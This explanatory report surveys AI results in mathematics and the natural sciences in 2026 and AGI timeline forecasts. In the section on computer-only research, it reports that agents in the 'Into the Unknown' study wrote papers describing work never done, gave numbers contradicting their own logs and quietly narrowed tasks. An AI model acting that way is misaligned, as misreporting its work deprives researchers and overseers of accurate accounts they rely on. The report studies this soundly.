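Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* an outside force such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Clay accepts either a proof that this never happens when *f* is zero or an example of a blowup, with or without a smooth force. OpenAI's system found an example with a force.

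OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers gave groups of AI agents different versions of the Millennium problems, with a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, without viscosity or outside force, in about 50 hours.
3. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
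4. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the start.
6. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, about as many as DeepMind used to train Gopher. An OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

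Much of the method came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built blowups by adding infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, but the force in the combined solution was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. The AI system took the remaining step of making the force smooth, which no person had managed, but it started from a promising published approach.

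There is also a dispute about whether it used only published work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with Alpöge, and they kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained on those sessions and got no answer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the private drafts didn't help, and if they did, the result would be weaker evidence for a forecast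 about public data.

### What a Lean proof checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Most Lean projects build on a shared library called Mathlib. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

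The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, which would reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and people believe a hard problem has been solved.

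An expert can check a two-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on long definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with essential definitions that run to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked some of the most intricate of these definitions.

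His post proposes four tests for a formal proof written by AI:

1. The formal statement matches the intended theorem.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. Reliable checkers accept the proof.

The last test is necessary because Lean itself has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

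Passing all four tests establishes that a theorem is true, but the accompanying paper may still be wrong. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The 166-page paper may therefore contain an argument that no computer has checked.

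### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers about one problem, the model produced such a result for roughly 9% of them. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is much less than the Navier–Stokes effort needed, so strong results no longer depend on thousands of agents.

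About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Xena warns that people haven't yet systematically applied all four tests even to these results. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more.

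OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals among about 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, but specialists need months to read so many papers and are likely to find more errors.

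Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era in mathematics. These opinions can all be reasonable, since Bauerschmidt was judging the writing and Douglas was judging the results.

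### The Riemann hypothesis and other claims

One of the manuscripts concerned the Riemann zeta function, which for large enough *s* is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that whenever ζ(s) is zero, apart from some known trivial cases, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. If so, prime numbers stray as little as possible from the formula that estimates how many there are. OpenAI's manuscript claimed only that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

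Six weeks later Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passes all four tests. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. This is the strongest result so far for AI in mathematics, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on a company's claims.

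Several other large claims followed OpenAI's first one, and their evidence differs:

| Result | Announced | Computer-checked proof | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | 8 September | Published | 166 pages, different from the code |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | About 1 million lines, accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI convened | 1,147 pages, withheld |
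| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | About 17 million lines, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | A four-page note |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | 20 November | Needed data file not yet released | 79 pages |

Clay said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI's model proved only the first half, existence, of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The second half, the mass gap, requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten called the existence proof a very important milestone but said it was unlikely to change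 how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is far off.

### Whether images, sound or video contributed

Like earlier successes of post-trained models, these achievements support the broad claim and tell us almost nothing about the narrow one.

The laboratories also disclose too little for anyone to trace the results to particular kinds of training data. OpenAI describes the agents, their tools and the number of tokens they wrote, but not the model's training data. It hasn't named the model or published the prompts for the 722 manuscripts. Nothing public shows that training on sound or video contributed to any of the results.

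A model can solve olympiad-level problems using text alone. DeepSeek released a text-only model, DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025. It trained one model to judge written proofs and used it to reward another for writing better ones. DeepSeek reported that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates. In July 2025, Google DeepMind had solved the same number of olympiad problems with a version of Gemini, a native multimodal model.

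Research mathematics offers no comparably clean case, as its most striking results come from closed models. A fair test would compare two large models with the same text, computation and post-training, only one of which had also learned from video. Wu and colleagues came closest to this, but with small models, and their multimodal data did not improve scores on harder competition problems. The advances in mathematics therefore do not directly support the transfer premise, and could be explained just as easily if it were false.

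### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Because a computer can check proofs, a system can easily discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes in under four days and did not have to wait for experiments.

AI is also making proofs faster to check. People needed about 20 years of work to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In August 2026 Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and Anthropic says that people wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had accepted a proof of that theorem since the 1990s, and Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise it, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude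 did it*. Formalising known results gives AI systems more checked material to build on, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a hasty attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Mathematicians also write down most of their subject. The papers by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Balaban contained what a system needed to continue their work. This makes the sufficiency premise more plausible in mathematics than in any laboratory science. Some knowledge still goes unwritten, such as an expert's sense of which approach will fail. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports.

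### What mathematicians still dispute

People chose the Millennium problems, and OpenAI's researchers decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. It is less clear who chose the questions in the 722 manuscripts. Some were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, AI systems can already do part of the work of choosing problems, although asking a new question is easier than asking one that matters to mathematicians.

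It is also too early to say whether AI systems can build theories, meaning concepts and methods that others can use on new problems. The Riemann proof may contain such ideas, but Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. His work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. He told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the first Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. These systems have surpassed human experts on some famous problems if the standard is finding true theorems, but a mathematician who values a proof mainly for what it explains may reasonably set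 a higher one.

The claim that AI systems are reliable without a checker is harder to defend. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading mathematicians wrote in their own specialities. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that without expert review it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct. The withdrawn papers show that this was still a problem in October. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a similar problem in their work on fluids. Lean confirmed the proof, but the models' explanation in English was barely readable, according to Scientific American, and the two men began working through it one step at a time.

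## What AI systems have achieved in the natural sciences, and what public data leaves out

The natural sciences are the hardest test of the sufficiency premise, which holds that public data contains everything expert science needs. A biologist who doubts a claim about an enzyme has to grow cells to test it, and may learn only after weeks that the first batch was contaminated. A model can also answer hard scientific questions whose answers are already known without being able to add anything to the science.

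### Questions with known answers

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a common test of scientific knowledge. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a web search wouldn't answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field got 65% right, or 74% after a correction for questions they later judged flawed. Skilled outsiders got 34%, though they had web access and spent more than half an hour on average. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that they held PhDs in other sciences.

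Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out, and guessing would give 25%. By 2026 the open model Qwen 3.5 had reached 79% on GPQA in the experiments with scanned pages. The experts' 65% isn't a fair baseline for Diamond, because the experts' correct answers were used to choose its questions. But a model that scores 79% across three sciences has a breadth few scientists have, as the outsiders' 34% suggests.

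Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is far broader, with 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Some questions include an image. Its makers screened out questions that the leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. No one person could serve as the human baseline, because nobody has studied all those subjects.

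*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-track test, produced by OpenAI, that aims to be closer to research. Olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote new physics, chemistry and biology problems for the olympiad track. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote open-ended tasks for the research track, of the kind that come up inside a research project. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the 25% probably understates what models can do now. The gap between the tracks is still informative because both scores come from the same model.

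*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach in physics. Physicists wrote self-contained problems like those a supervisor might give a junior researcher, with checkpoints that show where a model goes wrong. They found a "striking gap" between the models and the demands of physics research. This result dates from September 2025, when the best scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier were also still low, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

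Scientists also read figures and follow procedures, and LAB-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, covers both. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 0.83 and people scored 0.79 on Protocol QA, a set of written questions about laboratory procedures (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*). Figures may be harder, since the *SEAM* comparison found that models of 2025 often did worse when a problem came as a picture. A chemist who misreads one peak in a spectrum can end up with the wrong molecule.

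All of these tests have an answer key. Predicting the result of an experiment is a different skill, and *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models that reason well about science aren't reliably good at it. If this finding holds, a high GPQA score is a poor guide to whether a model can tell which experiment is worth running.

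### Research that needs only a computer

Much of science doesn't require a laboratory. Physicists simulate plasmas and chemists calculate the forces between atoms, and both can use public code and data. If models fail only because they lack measurements, they should do well at this work.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on follow-up studies that nobody had published. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, supplied 15 of their own papers in physics, chemistry, materials science and related computational fields. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up study and listed the conditions it would have to meet. One proposed study was to find how much hardware noise a particular quantum calculation can tolerate before its answer fails. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, the full list of conditions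 and internet access, with no time limit. They took about 14 hours per study on average.

None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that did not match the agent's own logs. The 21 papers that passed came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently, rarely reversed bad decisions and narrowed the task without saying so.

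A paper was rejected if it failed a single item, and an AI model did the grading. If a list had 50 items and the grader wrongly failed 2% of good ones, a faultless paper would pass only 0.98^50, or 36%, of the time. But if all 135 papers had been faultless, about 49 would still have passed, so grading errors of that size can't explain a score of zero. The grader was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models being tested. Grading its own papers may have raised its integrity scores, but it makes its failure to produce one acceptable paper more convincing.

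In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differs from the data a model for tabular data was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and further credit for experiments. The team asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results.

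The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They started from hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small and badly designed tests. In the persona project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents repeatedly requested AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews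 raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question in their own way. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same way, and *Into the Unknown*, which includes newer models, reports similar complaints about agents that don't backtrack. The two studies differ on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but they looked for deception, while the check in *Into the Unknown* also catches careless mismatches between a paper and its code.

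Neither study needed a laboratory, so missing measurements can't explain the failures, but missing records of how research gets done might. A published paper presents the approach that worked and seldom describes the ones the researchers abandoned, or why they abandoned them when they did. Training on millions of papers therefore gives a model very few examples of a scientist deciding to start again. If this is the cause, reinforcement learning on long projects could help, though someone would have to judge the projects.

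### Results that laboratories have confirmed

The clearest successes come from biology. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When Claude worked on all the targets in one session, 26.7% of the designs succeeded with one model and 22.6% with another. In many cases the designs improved on the winners of design competitions for the same targets.

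Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, rather than Anthropic, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* puts Twist's own total at 1,260 designs in under three weeks. This independent testing makes the result much stronger than a benchmark score. But roughly three in four designs failed, so laboratory measurements were still needed to identify the ones that worked. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges a binder is only the first step towards a drug.

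Specialised models have gone further in one respect, the design of whole genomes. Evo 1 and Evo 2 learn from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, and researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used them to write genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. A mixture of these viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. The researchers had fine-tuned both models for the task, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*.

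This supports the idea that predicting public data can teach a model something useful about biology. It is weaker support for the forecast, which is about one general model trained on text, sound and video. DNA databases are public but are none of these. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. It learned from a public archive of protein shapes that experimenters had measured over decades, so its success depended on their laboratory work as well as on public data.

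### The enzyme dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic's Jonah Cool was still describing AI agents as a way to free scientists from slow analysis so that people could make the discoveries (Fortune, 2026). By September, the company was claiming that Claude itself had discovered an unknown system in viruses with "only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026).

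The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read a molecule of RNA and make matching DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes how it went:

1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look through public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised.
2. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours.
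3. They reduced some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.
4. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme in a virus, recognised that it resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, and searched the literature to see whether anyone had described it.

Scientists already knew the enzyme. Anthropic claimed as new the repeats and a second protein next to them, and named the whole system ART.

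Laboratory work has confirmed only part of this. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and saw small RNA molecules again, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these molecules or that the system can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

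Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that his group recognised the repeats more than a year before the announcement, partly from the same 2022 data. They hadn't published, but Mestre had used Claude throughout and had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system.

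Mestre suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but says he can't be sure. Anthropic answered that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. Buckmaster made a very similar complaint about OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations. Outsiders can't settle either case without seeing the training data.

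On Anthropic's account, the episode is good evidence for the forecast, at least for the ability to notice patterns. The databases and the 2022 measurements were public, other researchers had looked at them, and the agents found a pattern that the published literature had missed. Mestre's independent work strengthens this evidence in one way, because an expert had judged the same pattern worth years of study. But if his drafts reached the model, the finding depended on private data and is little evidence of what public data can do. Either way, Claude's result is impressive for 21 hours of work, but it doesn't go beyond what a specialist had already found.

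### Skills that nobody writes down

Practical skill is the most familiar of the gaps that critics of the sufficiency premise see in public data. A written procedure may tell a student to mix a sample gently, but the student learns how gently by ruining a few samples. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make up for a lack of laboratory experience, in a trial meant to assess biosecurity risks. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks. Half could use the internet without language models, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time. In the group with models, 4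 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group.

A difference of one person is too small to show an effect by itself. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped somewhat or not at all. This is a modest result for models that were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. But the models are now more than a year old. The trial also tested only beginners, who may not know what to ask a model or may describe the problem badly. An experienced biologist might have found the same model much more useful.

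Instructional videos may convey part of this skill. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, and a model trained on such videos might learn to recognise a well-held pipette or a healthy culture. But everyone in the trial could watch YouTube for eight weeks, and more than nine in ten still didn't finish. Watching apparently has to be combined with practice, which public data can't supply.

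How much this matters depends on who does the lab work. A theorist doesn't need lab skills, and a biologist who leads a large group may not have held a pipette for years. A model that directed experiments as that biologist does would still need enough practical knowledge to tell whether a negative result means the experiment failed or the hypothesis is false, and much of that knowledge comes from having seen experiments fail.

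### Failed experiments and raw data

Journals prefer positive results, so a model learns from a biased record. Suppose chemists have tried a type of reaction on 100 compounds and it worked on 30. They publish 28 of the successes and 2 of the failures. A model that predicts the literature perfectly will expect the reaction to work 93% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Training on more papers of the same kind won't correct this. A model could learn from the many papers about publication bias that it should lower its estimate, but it still wouldn't know which of the unpublished compounds fail, which a chemist planning a synthesis needs to know. Drug companies and university groups have records of such failures in their notebooks.

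The lack of raw data is a weaker objection, because scientists share a lot of it. A paper usually prints a processed graph, but biologists deposit DNA sequences, protein structures and much else in public archives. Anthropic says its Claude Science product connects to more than 60 scientific databases. The enzyme search suggests that these archives contain findings nobody has noticed, because the researchers who ran the 2022 experiment recorded the small RNA molecules without studying where they came from.

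The archives are hard to use correctly, however. Databases label records inconsistently, and a model that takes a gene's position from the wrong version of a genome can reach a worthless conclusion, as Anthropic warns in a post on agents in biology. People who work with a database every day know its pitfalls but often haven't written them down. Better documentation would fix much of this, but it couldn't capture much of a surgeon's manual skill.

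### Facts that nobody has measured

Missing measurements would limit even a perfect reasoner. Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, could both explain the public data D. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between them after seeing the data are

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

The last factor compares how probable each hypothesis makes the data. If both make the data equally probable, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. More reasoning can reveal that the probabilities differ, but if they don't, only a new observation can distinguish the hypotheses.

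ART may be such a case. Some viruses use reverse transcriptases to fight other viruses, and ART could do the same or something unrelated, such as helping the virus copy itself. If the DNA sequences fit both ideas equally well, a biologist would have to disable ART and see how the virus behaves.

Scientists also need experiments to answer open questions, though. An expert biologist may still have to test an enzyme to learn what it does. A model should be allowed the same experiments as the people it is compared with. The premise then requires that a model can learn enough from public data to choose good experiments and interpret them as well as an expert would, even if the data doesn't contain the answers to open questions. A model that needs one measurement to settle one question can meet that standard, but a model that needs thousands of private measurements before it becomes competent cannot.

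### Models that direct laboratories

Supporters of the forecast therefore point out that a model can use tools and order experiments. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, describes a loop in which a general model interprets the goal and plans the work, specialised models predict protein shapes and design new proteins, and an automated laboratory makes and measures the designs. The general model then learns from the measurements and tries again.

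The binder results show that one pass through such a loop can work. It is somewhat unclear which part was responsible for the success, because specialised models trained on measured protein structures can contribute much of the chemistry. A general model that can select them when needed is still valuable, since scientists rely on specialised software too. But relying on these models goes beyond even the broad claim.

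For now, people do most of the physical work. Human scientists carried out every experiment on ART, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, though Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei didn't rule out Claude operating the equipment one day. Anthropic says its new way of doing biology required it to build its own laboratory, where one team both trains Claude in biology and runs experiments. Anthropic would have less reason to do this if it thought public data was enough, although it may simply want to test Claude's ideas faster.

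Theory and data analysis make up a lot of science and need no new experiments. But the studies by Lee's and Kirgis's teams tested this kind of research, and no agent produced an acceptable paper. The enzyme search went better, perhaps because the task was narrower. The agents had to find an odd pattern in a very large collection, which rewards patience and wide reading, and people then decided what to do with it.

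### Which fields the objections affect

The objections fall unevenly across the sciences, and a rough ranking is possible.

| Field | What a model can do with public data | What it most lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics | Derive predictions and check calculations | Measurements that decide between theories |
| Computational chemistry and materials science | Run simulations and improve the methods | Tests of whether the simulations match real materials |
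| Synthetic chemistry | Propose ways to make a compound | Failed reactions and practical skill |
| Molecular biology | Search sequence databases and design proteins | The functions of most genes, and practical skill |
| Medicine | Read trials and interpret scans | Private patient records and the effects of untried treatments |

Among the natural sciences, theoretical physics most resembles mathematics, because physicists publish their derivations and other people can check them. But a correct calculation may still not describe our universe. Computational chemistry comes next, because its data and code are largely public. Poor research judgement currently limits models there more than missing data does, and better training could improve their judgement quickly.

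In synthetic chemistry and molecular biology, the number of a model's ideas that a laboratory can test matters more than their quality. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fast. Protein binding is one of the quickest things to check in biology, which helps explain why it produced an early success. Checking is already harder for the phage designers. According to CAS, as genomes get longer, the number of designs they would have to build and screen grows much faster than the computation needed to produce them.

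Several problems are most severe in medicine, where the most useful records are private, errors can kill, and some results take years. Even if a model chose a better drug to test than any pharmacologist would have, measuring patients' five-year outcomes would still take five years.

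## What forecasters expect

In a November 2022 lecture, Aaronson suggested that in maybe five years people like him would use AI models as research assistants, "at the very least, to prove the lemmas in our papers". The best models then could solve high-school mathematics problems and were beginning to solve some competition problems. His prediction has already come true, ahead of the November 2027 date it implied. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models to produce a proof in their work on fluids, and an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026.

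Aaronson gave no probability, so one success is weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster. But few experts expected as much as he did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

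### Current forecasts

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

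According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes AGI will eventually arrive. An 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the overall chance rises steadily between the published dates, it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate because medians from many people don't combine exactly.

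Forecasters answering this question must also predict what the panel will think. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most panelists will take five more years to accept it should answer 2045. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute misread a question of this type in an earlier report and then corrected the report.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gave August 2028 as the date for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

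The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

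| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system passes four fairly modest tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including one in robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
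| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Automated researchers are worth more than the best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The main reason for the new 2027 forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

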